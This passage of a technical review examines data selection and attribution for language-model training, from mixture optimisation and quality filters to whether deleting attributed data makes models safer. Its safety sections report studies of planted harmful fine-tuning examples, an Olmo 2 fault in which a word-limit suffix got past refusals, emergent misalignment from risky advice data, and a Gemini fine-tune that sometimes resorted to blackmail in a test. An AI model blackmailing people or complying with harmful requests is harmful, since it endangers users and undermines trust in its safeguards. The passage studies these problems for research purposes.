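Researchers still disagree about how small a proxy model can be. Chen and colleagues trained proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared how they ranked them. The rank correlation was 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters and about 0.9 for those with 15 million or more. They also concluded from RegMix's public code that its "1 million" models were closer to 15 million, which would explain why they worked. Tan and colleagues advise caution below 500 million parameters because smaller models gave them noisy proportions on industrial data. However, they publish no figures for this, and their own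 pretraining experiment used a far smaller proxy. I expect both reports are right about their own data. None of these ranking tests goes beyond 1 billion parameters, so the assumption that rankings carry over to the largest models is still an extrapolation.

### How the Olmo models got their mixtures

The Allen Institute documents its choices, so its Olmo models show how practice has changed. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the previous generation's second stage of training, in which filtered web text supplied about half the tokens. The team found it best to keep each source's proportion roughly constant as the token budget grew, which meant repeating the small sources. The 300-billion-token mixture used the mathematics data and Wikipedia four times each.

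For Olmo 3, the team used a procedure much like RegMix. Ettinger and colleagues applied it to the main sources, to topics within the web pages and PDFs, and to programming languages within the code. Chen and colleagues give the details. They train proxies with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, then fit a separate curve for each of 52 tasks. For task i and mixture p, the predicted loss is

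cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ · p)

where cᵢ and the list of weights Aᵢ come from the proxy runs. The chosen mixture minimises the average prediction, with two safeguards. The first is a limit on repetition. If code makes up 5% of the available text, and the run needs as many tokens as there are in total, a 40% share would repeat the code eight times. Chen and colleagues usually allow four. The second is a penalty for moving far from the sources' natural proportions. Without it, the search found mixtures with a better predicted loss but a worse actual one, because it exploited errors in the fitted curves.

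The team's sources kept changing during development, and repeating the full search each time would have been wasteful, so the team froze the ratios among unchanged sources and treated them as a single source. Suppose three sources have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and a fourth is added. The team searches only for the split between the old group and the new source. If the old group gets 40% and the new source 60%, the final shares are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

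In a simulation with five such changes, this needed 216 proxy runs instead of 832 and kept 95% of the improvement over natural proportions. Even 832 runs would take less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the largest Olmo 3 model. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained on the best mixture reached the final loss of one trained on natural proportions in a third of the training steps.

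Olmo 3 set source proportions and also used its quality classifier to choose among web pages. Neither step involved computing the influence of individual documents.

### Which level to choose

Setting source proportions suits a long pretraining run with a broad target, especially if the sources are already filtered. Scoring billions of documents takes a lot of compute, and the scores go out of date, while a few hundred small runs take almost no compute by comparison. Those runs also measure the effect of real training, so leaving out a source shows the combined effect of any duplicates in it. Equal proportions are often hard to beat, so a developer should still include them in the comparison.

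Scoring documents makes more sense when good and bad text share a source and no available label separates them. Their effects can then cancel out within the source, which Matlin and colleagues name as one of the conditions under which attribution is worth the computation. Scoring also suits narrow targets, where the few useful documents may be scattered across many sources, and small fine-tuning sets, where computing every gradient is feasible. It suits the health assistant well because the target is narrow and there are only 6,000 forum answers, with good and bad ones mixed together.

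A developer who is unsure could score a few thousand documents from each source before deciding. If the averages differ between sources and the scores within each source are similar, setting proportions will capture most of the benefit. If the scores vary widely within a source, the next step is to rescore the same documents with a model trained from a different random seed. If the differences persist, they are a reason to split the source or select within it. Otherwise they were noise, and selecting documents based on them would only have carried that noise into the training set.

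## Do the gains survive comparison with cheap quality filters?

Most of the gains described so far are relative to randomly chosen text. Few developers train on random text, because simple filters can remove the worst of the web with very little computation. Attribution is worth its extra computation only if it beats these filters or improves results when combined with them.

### Rules, classifiers and word overlap

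The simplest filters are rules about a text's form. The rules used to build C4, the web collection that DsDm selected from, remove lines that don't end in a punctuation mark and pages that are very short or contain a curly bracket, which usually means code. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) tested such rules by training otherwise identical models with and without them. The punctuation rule improved scores on HellaSwag, the passage-continuation test, more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. C4's other rules together did better and removed only about 7%.

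Filtering rules are expensive to find, even though they are cheap to apply. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models to find theirs, using an estimated 80,000 hours on H100 processors, or about $160,000 at the $2 an hour implied by the figures for Olmo 3. Some of the results were hard to predict. Removing duplicates across all 96 crawls of the web barely helped, and in one old crawl it kept 10% of the text, which was worse than the text it removed. Removing duplicates within each crawl separately worked better. Other developers can now copy these choices without paying for the experiments.

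Other filters use a quality classifier, as the Olmo team did. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a testbed in which only the training data varies, and used it to compare several filters on web text that rules had already cleaned. Each filter supplied 28.8 billion tokens for a model with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Filter | Average score on 22 tasks (0 = guessing, 100 = perfect) |
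|---|---|
| Rules only | 27.5 |
| Keep the pages that other pages link to most | 26.1 |
| Remove pages with similar content | 27.1 |
| Ask a language model whether each page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Keep pages with low perplexity | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. For the perplexity filter, Li, Fang and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, then kept the web pages with the lowest perplexity under that model.

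The winner, fastText, is a much simpler program that looks at words and pairs of words. It learned from about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and half were good examples, made up of synthetic instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The choice of good examples made a large difference. When Li, Fang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the top-scoring 10% of pages, it scored 41.0 with these examples, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. The team had too little compute to study how much results vary between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

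FineWeb-Edu, another popular dataset, selects web pages by a score for educational value. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), the language model Llama-3-70B rated 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5, and a small model learned to predict the ratings. Dropping every page with a predicted rating below 3 removed about 92% of the data and left 1.3 trillion tokens. If the pages Llama-3-70B rated averaged 1,000 tokens, rating them took about a quarter of the compute needed to train one of the 1.4-billion-parameter models in the table.

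For fine-tuning, the option that needs the least compute is BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks examples by the words they share with the target. It would rank a false answer about a drug as highly as a true one that used the same words.

### Why quality classifiers work

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) shows that a classifier only partly selects web pages for their resemblance to its good examples. A page's score depends on the ratio of how common that kind of page is among the good examples to how common it is on the web. Suppose plain health articles make up 4% of the good examples and 2% of the web, while worked explanations make up 1% and 0.1%. The articles are more typical of the good examples, but the explanations score higher because their ratio is 10 instead of 2.

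Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of web text made by a classifier. Stricter selection generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. But for every set of good examples except the science questions, the loss on those examples first fell and then rose as selection became stricter. For two of the sets, the strictest selections gave a higher loss than no filtering. The classifier improved the models mainly by removing text typical of the noisy web.

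This matters for attribution because noise is the easiest thing to remove. If much of the benefit of influence scores comes from avoiding spam and garbled pages, a classifier can provide that benefit with a tiny fraction of the compute. The extra compute is worthwhile only if attribution does better on the pages a classifier gets wrong, and there are plenty of these. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier built to the fastText recipe above and reported that many pages with a score of zero were well written and informative. News articles scored badly, apparently because they don't look like questions and answers.

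### Counting the cost of the scores

Computing an example's gradient takes a forward pass through the model and a backward pass, which needs about twice as much computation. The total is about three forward passes, the same as for training on the example once. Suppose a developer has 100,000 fine-tuning examples and wants to keep the best 5,000. If training on one example costs one unit, then:

- scoring with the model that the developer will train costs 100,000 units, plus 5,000 for training, which is more than training on the whole pool once;
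- scoring with a model a tenth of the size costs 10,000 units, for a total of 15,000;
- scoring with the full-sized model but sharing the gradients among 20 tasks costs 5,000 units per task, for a total of 10,000; and
- choosing by word overlap costs almost nothing, so the total is about 5,000.

In the second case, a developer who used word overlap could train on 15,000 examples for the same total. The 5,000 examples chosen by gradients would have to be better than those 15,000.

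Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, made this comparison by fine-tuning over 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each one on between 2.5% and 100% of a pool of 95.7 million tokens. The targets were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBH (hard reasoning problems) and IFEval (following instructions). They compared random selection with four methods: BM25, similarity between text embeddings, perplexity, and LESS, which compares gradients. They computed the perplexities and gradients with a 7-billion-parameter model, regardless of the size of the model to be trained.

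LESS costs more than the simple sum suggests, because it also needs a short training run and gradients at several checkpoints. Yin and Rush's operation counts give the following selection costs, as a share of the compute for one training pass over the whole pool:

| Method | Training a 7B model | Training a 13B model | Training a 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
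| Embeddings | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 34% | 18% | 3% |
| LESS | 184% | 98% | 17% |

These figures may understate the computation LESS requires. Yin and Rush inferred the amount needed for its gradients from running times, but computing a gradient for every example at four checkpoints should take about as much as four training passes.

When Yin and Rush counted only the compute for training, LESS consistently gave the best results. Once they included the compute for selection, BM25 and embeddings did best for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. At 70 billion parameters, perplexity and LESS became worthwhile when the developer trained on more than about 5% of the data. From curves fitted to the smaller runs, they estimate that the trained model has to be about 5 times the size of the scoring model for perplexity to be worthwhile, and about 10 times for LESS.

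Sharing the gradients among tasks also helped. For a 7-billion-parameter model with MMLU as the target, LESS matched the best low-compute methods when 10 tasks shared the gradients and beat them when 20 did. For a 13-billion-parameter model, it matched them at 5 tasks and beat them at 10. With IFEval as the target at that size, it matched them at 2 tasks and beat them at 5.

Yin and Rush trained each model for only one pass over its data, whereas several passes over a selected set would spread the compute used for scoring over more training. They also kept training settings mostly fixed and didn't test quality classifiers.

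Being compute-optimal may also matter less in fine-tuning than the comparison implies. Xia and colleagues' LESS run took about 54 hours on one A100 processor, which costs roughly $110 at $2 an hour. A company that wants the best possible health assistant would gladly spend that for a small improvement, even if spending it on training would have been more efficient. In pretraining, where the pool holds trillions of tokens, the same proportions amount to millions of dollars.

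Attribution scores that took less compute would compare better with quality filters, but only if the selection rule is good. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) saves compute by reusing old gradients instead of recomputing all of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method scored 12.2 points above random selection when it also limited how many examples came from each source and each range of prompt lengths. Selection without these limits scored 12.5 points below random selection. The random selection had no such limits, so some of the improvement may come from the limits and not from the gradients.

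### When keeping everything works best

The best filter also depends on how much compute is available for training. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (Wan, Zhang and Jin, 2025) shows this with a small network learning a curve. The network learned better from points that showed only the overall straight-line trend when training was short, but better from points that also showed the wiggles around the line when training was longer.

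In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ask whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. A filter always removes some useful text along with the bad, and a model that trains for long enough has to reuse whatever text is left.

Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters. Three used a single rule each, keeping only English text (28% of the tokens), pages without much repetition (45%) or pages with enough common English words (50%). The fourth combined these and similar rules and kept 13%. The fifth added deduplication and the fastText classifier and kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They then trained models of several sizes on each version for as long as it seemed to help, and measured the average loss on three collections of cleaner text.

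The unfiltered sample was the worst choice at first, but after enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never did as well on it as on the first four filtered versions. The strictest filter had only 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues gave it 100 million to check whether it had lost because it had too little data, and it still did worse than the unfiltered sample.

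Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added junk text. In one test, they shuffled the words within extra web pages, which destroys the grammar but keeps each page's vocabulary. For the 330-million-parameter model, adding up to four times as much shuffled text as real text eventually lowered the loss. Adding eight times as much had not yet lowered it when training stopped. Random strings of letters were mostly harmless to large models. They suggest that a large enough model can learn from bad text without interfering with what it learns from good text, while a small model has to trade one off against the other.

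The training needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grows quickly with the amount of text. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to a pool of 240 trillion tokens and forecast that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs and ten times a published forecast for 2030.

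The forecast extrapolates results from 10 billion tokens by a factor of 24,000. It also compares the unfiltered text only with the rule-based filter, so the crossover with a good classifier could come later. Small random samples contain fewer duplicates than the full web, and the sample predates 2023, so it contains little text written by AI. Filters still help at ordinary scales. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on random tokens.

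False statements are another exception. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough documents state it. In their simplified model, a filter helps only if it removes documents with the wrong answer at a higher rate than documents with the right one. Suppose 80% of the documents about a drug are right. A filter that keeps half of the right ones and a quarter of the wrong ones raises the share to 89%, while a filter that keeps 2% of both leaves it at 80%.

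This may not be a serious problem for the web as a whole. In a small check on medical genetics questions, pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by about 12 to 1. But in the health assistant's forum, half of the answers recommend folk remedies, and a fluent false answer can easily pass a filter based on style. Attribution that targets correct answers is more likely to catch it, but the experiment doesn't test this because none of its five filters used attribution.

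### A better model, or the same model sooner?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, distinguish two benefits of choosing data. Acceleration means reaching the same performance with less training. Advancement means reaching performance that no amount of training on the original data could reach.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that if the training data have the same distribution as the target, training on an unlimited supply of them minimises the target loss directly. No other selection can do better, so choosing data can only save time. Selection can improve the final result only when the training data differ from the target in a way that selection can correct. They work this out in detail for a perceptron, a very simple classifier, and then test the conclusion on language models.

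They also propose a way to check for a mismatch between the training data and the target before running data selection. The developer trains one model on the original data and subtracts its loss on the training text from its loss on the target. Some text is inherently harder to predict, so the developer computes the same difference for a reference model that hasn't trained on that data. The gap between the two differences is the diagnostic, written Δ. Suppose the first model has a loss of 3.0 on the target and 2.6 on its training text, and the reference model has losses of 2.9 and 2.7. The differences are 0.4 and 0.2, so Δ is 0.2. With several sources, the developer adds up the gaps. A value near zero suggests that selection will only speed up training, although two distributions can differ in ways that average losses don't reveal.

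For the main test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on SlimPajama, a collection with seven sources. They compared equal proportions with five methods of optimising the mixture, including RegMix, which fits a regression to many small training runs:

| Setting | Δ | Perplexity, equal proportions | Perplexity, optimised mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target weights all seven sources equally | 0.076 | 19.71 | 19.66 to 20.17 |
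| Only 300 million tokens available, so small sources repeat | 0.649 | 28.60 | 26.02 to 28.24 |
| Target is a source missing from the training data | 0.468 | 49.19 | 40.17 to 41.08 |

In the first setting, no method clearly beat equal proportions. RegMix led by 3.5 points of perplexity partway through training, but the lead disappeared by the end. DoGE, the method closest to attribution, had the highest perplexity. It weights sources by how well their gradients match the target's. In the other two settings, every method improved on equal proportions.

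The results for choosing individual pieces of text were similar. A 1.1-billion-parameter model continued training on mathematical web pages. When the target was more of the same pages, training on everything averaged 17.2% on eight tests, and the selection methods scored between 14.3% and 17.5%. When the target was a set of worked mathematics problems, the two methods that used the target reached 27.1% and 31.3%, while those that ignored it gained nothing.

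These results seem to conflict with those of Mohri and colleagues. Raw web text is a poor match for the clean text used to measure loss, yet filtering didn't give the best model in the end. Model size may explain the difference. A perceptron has to fit everything it learns with a single compromise, so the proportions matter even with unlimited data. A large language model can learn several kinds of text at once, so having enough of the right kind may matter more than the proportions. The larger models that Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained fit this explanation loosely. With the missing source as target, the best-tested method cut perplexity by 18% at 160 million parameters and by 13% at 1.1 billion. All of their gains come from limited training runs, so some might still fade with more compute.

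### Reusable properties instead of rankings

Matlin and colleagues accept that a ranking of documents may not be worth the computation it requires. A developer can use the ranking for one training run, and the next model needs a new one. They argue that developers should instead use attribution to learn why certain documents help. If the top-ranked documents share a property, such as a step-by-step structure, the developer can build a filter for that property that takes little compute and use it on new data without computing more gradients.

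Attribution could help discover quality filters by revealing properties that highly ranked documents share. Existing filters came from guesses and hundreds of trial runs, and the set of good examples that worked best was a surprise. Attribution might suggest better candidates, but a shared property isn't necessarily why the documents help. For instance, long documents might rank highly because of their subject, in which case filtering for length would be useless.

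Matlin and colleagues propose a test that counts all the compute each method uses. In their example, researchers train a model with up to 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, compute attribution scores at ten checkpoints, and turn the property they find into a filter. They then apply the filter to 20 billion tokens not used in the search and train a new model on 10 billion of them. Competing methods, including perplexity filters, classifiers and mixture optimisation, get the same total compute and can use any they save for extra training. The test requires at least three runs per method. The attribution-based filter has to beat the best competitor on new tasks without a significant loss elsewhere, and failing for two different skills would refute the proposal at that scale.

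Counting the compute used for attribution makes this a very demanding test if the results are used for only one training run. Scoring 10 billion tokens at ten checkpoints takes about as much compute as training on 100 billion tokens, so a developer using a simple quality filter could train on about eleven times as many tokens with the same total compute. But if the filter found through attribution works at larger scales, finding it would take less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the largest Olmo 3 model. A fair assessment should report both the compute used to find the filter and how many later runs can use it. Matlin and colleagues present no experiments of their own, so whether attribution finds properties that such a filter could use remains open.

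### How large is the capability gain?

For general pretraining, attribution seems to improve models modestly, and the choice among quality filters that take less compute can matter just as much. DsDm's best result, averaged over 15 benchmarks, was equivalent to doubling the compute. In Li, Fang and colleagues' tests, replacing one of these simpler filters with another helped more than doubling the training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 44.1 after training on 140 billion tokens chosen by their fastText classifier, compared with 41.9 after training on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu.

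The evidence includes few direct comparisons between the best attribution methods and the best quality filters. Li, Fang and colleagues didn't test attribution, and Yin and Rush didn't test classifiers. DsDm beat three standard filters, but the test used C4, which had already been cleaned with rules, and came some months before the fastText recipe appeared. Attribution might add a useful gain on top of a good classifier, but nothing here suggests that the gain would be large for a general-purpose model.

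Attribution is more promising for a narrow skill that the available data rarely teach. In that case, the data differ greatly from the target, a classifier trained on general good writing is little help, and a small model can often score examples for a larger one. Even so, much of the gain comes from having a good target, which doesn't require influence functions. In the mathematics experiment, one of the two successful methods, RHO-1, only compares a model's loss on each token with that of a second model trained on text like the target. It gained about 10 points, compared with 14 for the better method. A developer with a few hundred good examples of the skill should therefore try word overlap and a similar loss comparison first, and use gradients only if they find useful examples that those methods miss.

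## Does removing the data that attribution points to make a model safer?

If the developer of the health assistant wants to delete the documents behind its harmful answers, they could reasonably start with the fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini, the company's language model, seem to come from pretraining plus fine-tuning on example answers. Later stages such as reinforcement learning seem to matter less.

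Testing a deletion requires retraining the model without the flagged documents and comparing it with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen documents. By this test, deleting the flagged documents has sometimes removed most of a harmful behaviour and sometimes had no effect. The result seems to depend largely on whether a limited set of examples caused the behaviour.

### Deleting documents and suppressing tokens

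In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried deletion alone. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to score each passage by its influence on toxic completions, removed the highest-scoring passages and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by a third, but perplexity rose by 21% and accuracy on a passage-completion test fell by 13%.

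The scores had two flaws. Writing an insult mostly takes ordinary English, so documents full of common words and punctuation scored highly. A single score for a long document can also be too low to flag one toxic sentence, or high enough to flag a thousand harmless words along with it. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the average gradient of harmless completions from that of toxic ones, and scored every token separately. They selected the top-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the training data, starting with the documents where high scores were densest.

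They also changed what happens to the selected tokens. The new training loss is

−Σ log P(other tokens) + λ Σ log P(selected tokens)

The first sum is the usual loss. The second has the opposite sign, so training with λ = 1, the value used in the main tests, lowers the probability of the selected tokens. With λ = 0, the loss just leaves those tokens out.

These are the results for a model with 1 billion parameters. A prompt counts as toxic if at least one of 25 completions is.

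| Method | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Remove documents with banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 |
| Preference training against toxic answers | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| Remove documents flagged by a toxicity classifier | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| Steer each word with a second model | 13.8% | Not reported |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 |

Across four models with up to 1 billion parameters, the share of toxic prompts fell by a factor of 7 to 10, and the average score of the most toxic completion fell by a factor of 4 to 5.5. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising 4% to 29%. When the team applied the method while fine-tuning an existing model, the share of toxic prompts still fell by a factor of 4 to 8, but perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

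Attribution accounts for only part of this improvement. For a model with 410 million parameters, skipping the selected tokens cut the share of toxic prompts from 57.5% to 26%, somewhat better than the 33.4% from removing documents with the classifier. Penalising the same tokens cut it to 9%. Choosing tokens by attribution therefore helped, but a large part of the lead over filtering comes from the penalty. A developer could also penalise tokens chosen by a classifier, but none of the other methods in the comparison did so. The penalty also needs careful tuning, since the models began repeating tokens endlessly at values of λ above 1.

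Suppression and document filtering may work best together. *DETER* (2026) suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining to make that knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning. In a 113-million-parameter model, suppression worked without filtering, but combining the two gave a much better trade-off with general performance.

Scoring 1 billion tokens took 145 hours on one H100 processor with a 1-billion-parameter model, and 7.5 hours with a 160-million-parameter proxy and faster arithmetic. The small proxy chose tokens about as well as larger ones. Coalson and colleagues still consider the method impractical for the largest models and datasets, but at the proxy's speed, scoring Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 44,000 processor-hours, or 3% of the time spent training the largest version. It is unknown whether such a small proxy would choose tokens well for a model 200 times its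 size.

### Finding a few planted examples

In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for 97 harmful conversations in a fine-tuning set of about 41,800 examples. Their method, DABUF, ranks training examples by how similar their gradients are to those of a target. Using the model's own harmful answers as the target worked poorly, because long answers consist mostly of harmless words. They therefore ran a moderation classifier over the training set and checked its candidates by hand (always fewer than 200). They used the confirmed examples as the target, so DABUF partly extends the classifier's findings.

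With Llama-3-8B, 51 of DABUF's top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 46 for WildGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. In a second dataset, DABUF found 57 and WildGuard 59. Yet after retraining without each method's top 100, the model complied with 5% of harmful test requests when DABUF had chosen the examples to remove and 15% when WildGuard had. When another classifier, Llama Guard, chose them, the model complied with 50%, the same as with no filtering, although Llama Guard had also found 57 harmful examples.

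One would expect this if some harmful examples do far more damage than others and attribution finds the damaging ones. But the second dataset had only 20 test requests, so 5% and 15% correspond to one and three requests. The first had 30, and the Llama model's lead over WildGuard there was one request. A Llama model trained on the harmless data alone already complied with two thirds of those 30 requests, which left little room for any filter to make the model safer.

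Pan and colleagues also tested DABUF on gender bias, which most moderation classifiers don't cover. They added 150 biased biographies to 10,000 others and measured how much more often the model correctly identified male physicians as physicians than female ones. Removing the 100 examples DABUF ranked highest lowered the gap from 0.16 to 0.14 for Llama and from 0.08 to 0.02 for Gemma. Removing examples chosen by text similarity raised Llama's gap to 0.28. DABUF was clearly better at finding the biased examples, but Llama's improvement is too small to mean much.

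### Harmful compliance in Olmo 2

Planted examples are unusually easy targets because they come from one source and differ from everything around them. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a fault in Olmo 2 that nobody had planted. The model was fine-tuned and then given preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. After fine-tuning, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After preference training, it still refused the original request but complied 95% of the time when the user added "no more than 50 words".

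To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

1. Collect 150 harmful requests that show the fault, each with the old refusal and the new compliant answer.
2. Average the activations over each answer, subtract the refusal's from the compliant answer's, and average the differences. The result, called a probe, is a direction that represents the change in behaviour.
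3. For each training pair, subtract the rejected answer's average activations from the accepted answer's.
4. Rank the pairs by how closely this difference points in the probe's direction.

The method needs no gradients or Hessian. It doesn't estimate what would happen if a pair were absent, so retraining is needed to show that the pairs matter.

In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer typically complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The dataset's makers had asked GPT-4o to grade several models' answers and accepted the one with the highest grade, a method that sometimes rewarded compliance. Removing the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs reduced harmful answers on 120 test prompts by 63%. Switching the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, but slightly worsened performance on school mathematics. The answers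 in the dataset came from 20 language models, and Xiao and Aranguri got the largest reduction, 84%, by the cruder step of dropping every pair that involved any of the four models most closely linked to the fault.

Ranking the pairs with the probe took about $30 of processor time, compared with $320 for a version of LESS and $500 for a language model that judged each pair's toxicity. These figures exclude the cost of generating and scoring about 3.2 million answers to find the 150 requests, a step that the probe and LESS needed but the judge didn't. LESS and the judge did better than the probe when the fewest pairs were removed. Filtering also made the models slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

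### The habits that filtering could not remove

The main negative result came in July 2026. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, started from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model as it was before fine-tuning. They trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official fine-tuning data, and picked seven behaviours that became more common:

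- using bold type and other structured formatting;
- presenting both sides of a question;
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism;
- leaning politically liberal;
- favouring the Chinese Communist Party's positions;
- telling users that their feelings are valid; and
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

For each behaviour, they ranked all the examples by several methods, including EK-FAC, a comparison of activations like Goodfire's, a probe trained to distinguish answers that showed the behaviour from those that didn't, and a language-model judge that read every example. They removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained, and tested the new model on 100 questions per behaviour.

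Whichever method ranked the examples, removing the top-ranked ones was generally no better than removing random ones. The exception was refusal. The probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that fine-tuning run had gone badly, and the model behaved on every measure as if it had hardly been fine-tuned. The most striking failure involved the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", but the model still used the phrase as often after fifty times that many examples were removed.

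One possible reason is that the rankings were bad. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
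| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The judge and the probe worked well here, so the methods alone can't explain their failure on the other habits. EK-FAC did little better than random removal, and the difference could be due to chance with 800 answers. It removed more of the risky examples than comparing activations did, but left twice as much misalignment, apparently because it missed the examples that mattered most. With DABUF, by contrast, the attribution method seemed to find the most damaging examples.

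The control doesn't completely rule out a problem with the judge. The judge had instructions to ignore each example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical agreement. These are plausible clues to emotional validation but odd clues to the use of bold type.

Two more experiments support the same conclusion. In the first, fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced all the behaviours except refusal, though bold type and validating feelings were weaker. The model did refuse when the training data also included the quarter of the examples ranked highest for refusal, which is good evidence that those examples teach refusal. In the second, removing the bold markers from the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used bold.

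Refusal is an exception, because Rosser and Lee managed to remove the model's tendency to turn down harmful requests. But that tendency is a safeguard, so removing it does not make the model safer.

### What readers disputed

Commenters on the post thought its title was too broad, and an author agreed that the work doesn't cover pretraining. Filtering pretraining data can work well. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes models pretrained on data from which text about biological threats had been filtered out. Even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject, these models did noticeably worse on a test of it than models pretrained on unfiltered data. Filtering suits dangerous knowledge better than conversational habits, because a model can't easily reconstruct specialist facts from unrelated text.

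Another reader used Claude to make a quick attempt at replicating the experiment with bold type. Removing bold markers did help when it covered the right examples and not just coding problems. The reader also found that the original model used bold in 69% of its answers when prompted in a chat format, whereas the post had reported a rise from 29% to 96% during fine-tuning. If the 69% figure is right, fine-tuning caused much less of the habit than the post suggested. The reader cautioned that the replication might contain subtle errors.

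The fine-tuning was also much lighter than the official Olmo 3 model's. Only 49% of the resulting model's answers were usable replies from an assistant, compared with 98% for the official model. With 100 questions per behaviour, the tests could easily have missed a small benefit from filtering, but they were very unlikely to miss a reduction as large as Goodfire's. The broad conclusion therefore probably holds for this model.

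### Spread through the data, or there from the start?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Nearly every fine-tuning example may contribute a little to the habits. Or the model may have learned them before fine-tuning, as part of the character of a helpful assistant, in which case fine-tuning only brings that character out.

Filtering by attribution would fail if every example contributed equally to the behavior, or if any small subset were enough to produce it. Suppose the health assistant reassures people too readily. If all 6,000 forum answers contribute equally, deleting 10% of them removes 10% of the effect, and no ranking can do better than choosing at random. If the model can already imitate a reassuring adviser, and any 500 answers are enough to make it do so, then deleting 90% of the answers changes nothing, because 600 remain.

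For most of the habits, the evidence favours the second explanation. Olmo 3's later pretraining stages included much reasoning and assistant-style text, some of it from the same collection as the fine-tuning data. Just starting the model's reply with "Okay," made it behave more like the fine-tuned model, and for some habits it then matched the fine-tuned model fully. When Rosser and Lee started from a version without this later pretraining, filtering became somewhat more effective, especially against validating feelings. Fine-tuning does seem to teach that habit, yet it was hard to filter out of the main model, so the first explanation may be right for it.

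Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* (2026) distinguishes between removing data and replacing it. The team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data. When a larger Gemini model wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits largely disappeared when the team used the answers from Olmo's dataset, which other companies' models had written.

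The team then changed only the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed the confusion about dates. Dropping the same prompts had almost no effect, because the model picked up the trait from the remaining Gemini answers. The team found the same pattern for blackmail, using 540 prompts that involved role play. Google DeepMind concludes that removal-based attribution suits behaviours that depend on a few particular examples, but works poorly when any large enough part of the data would produce the behaviour.

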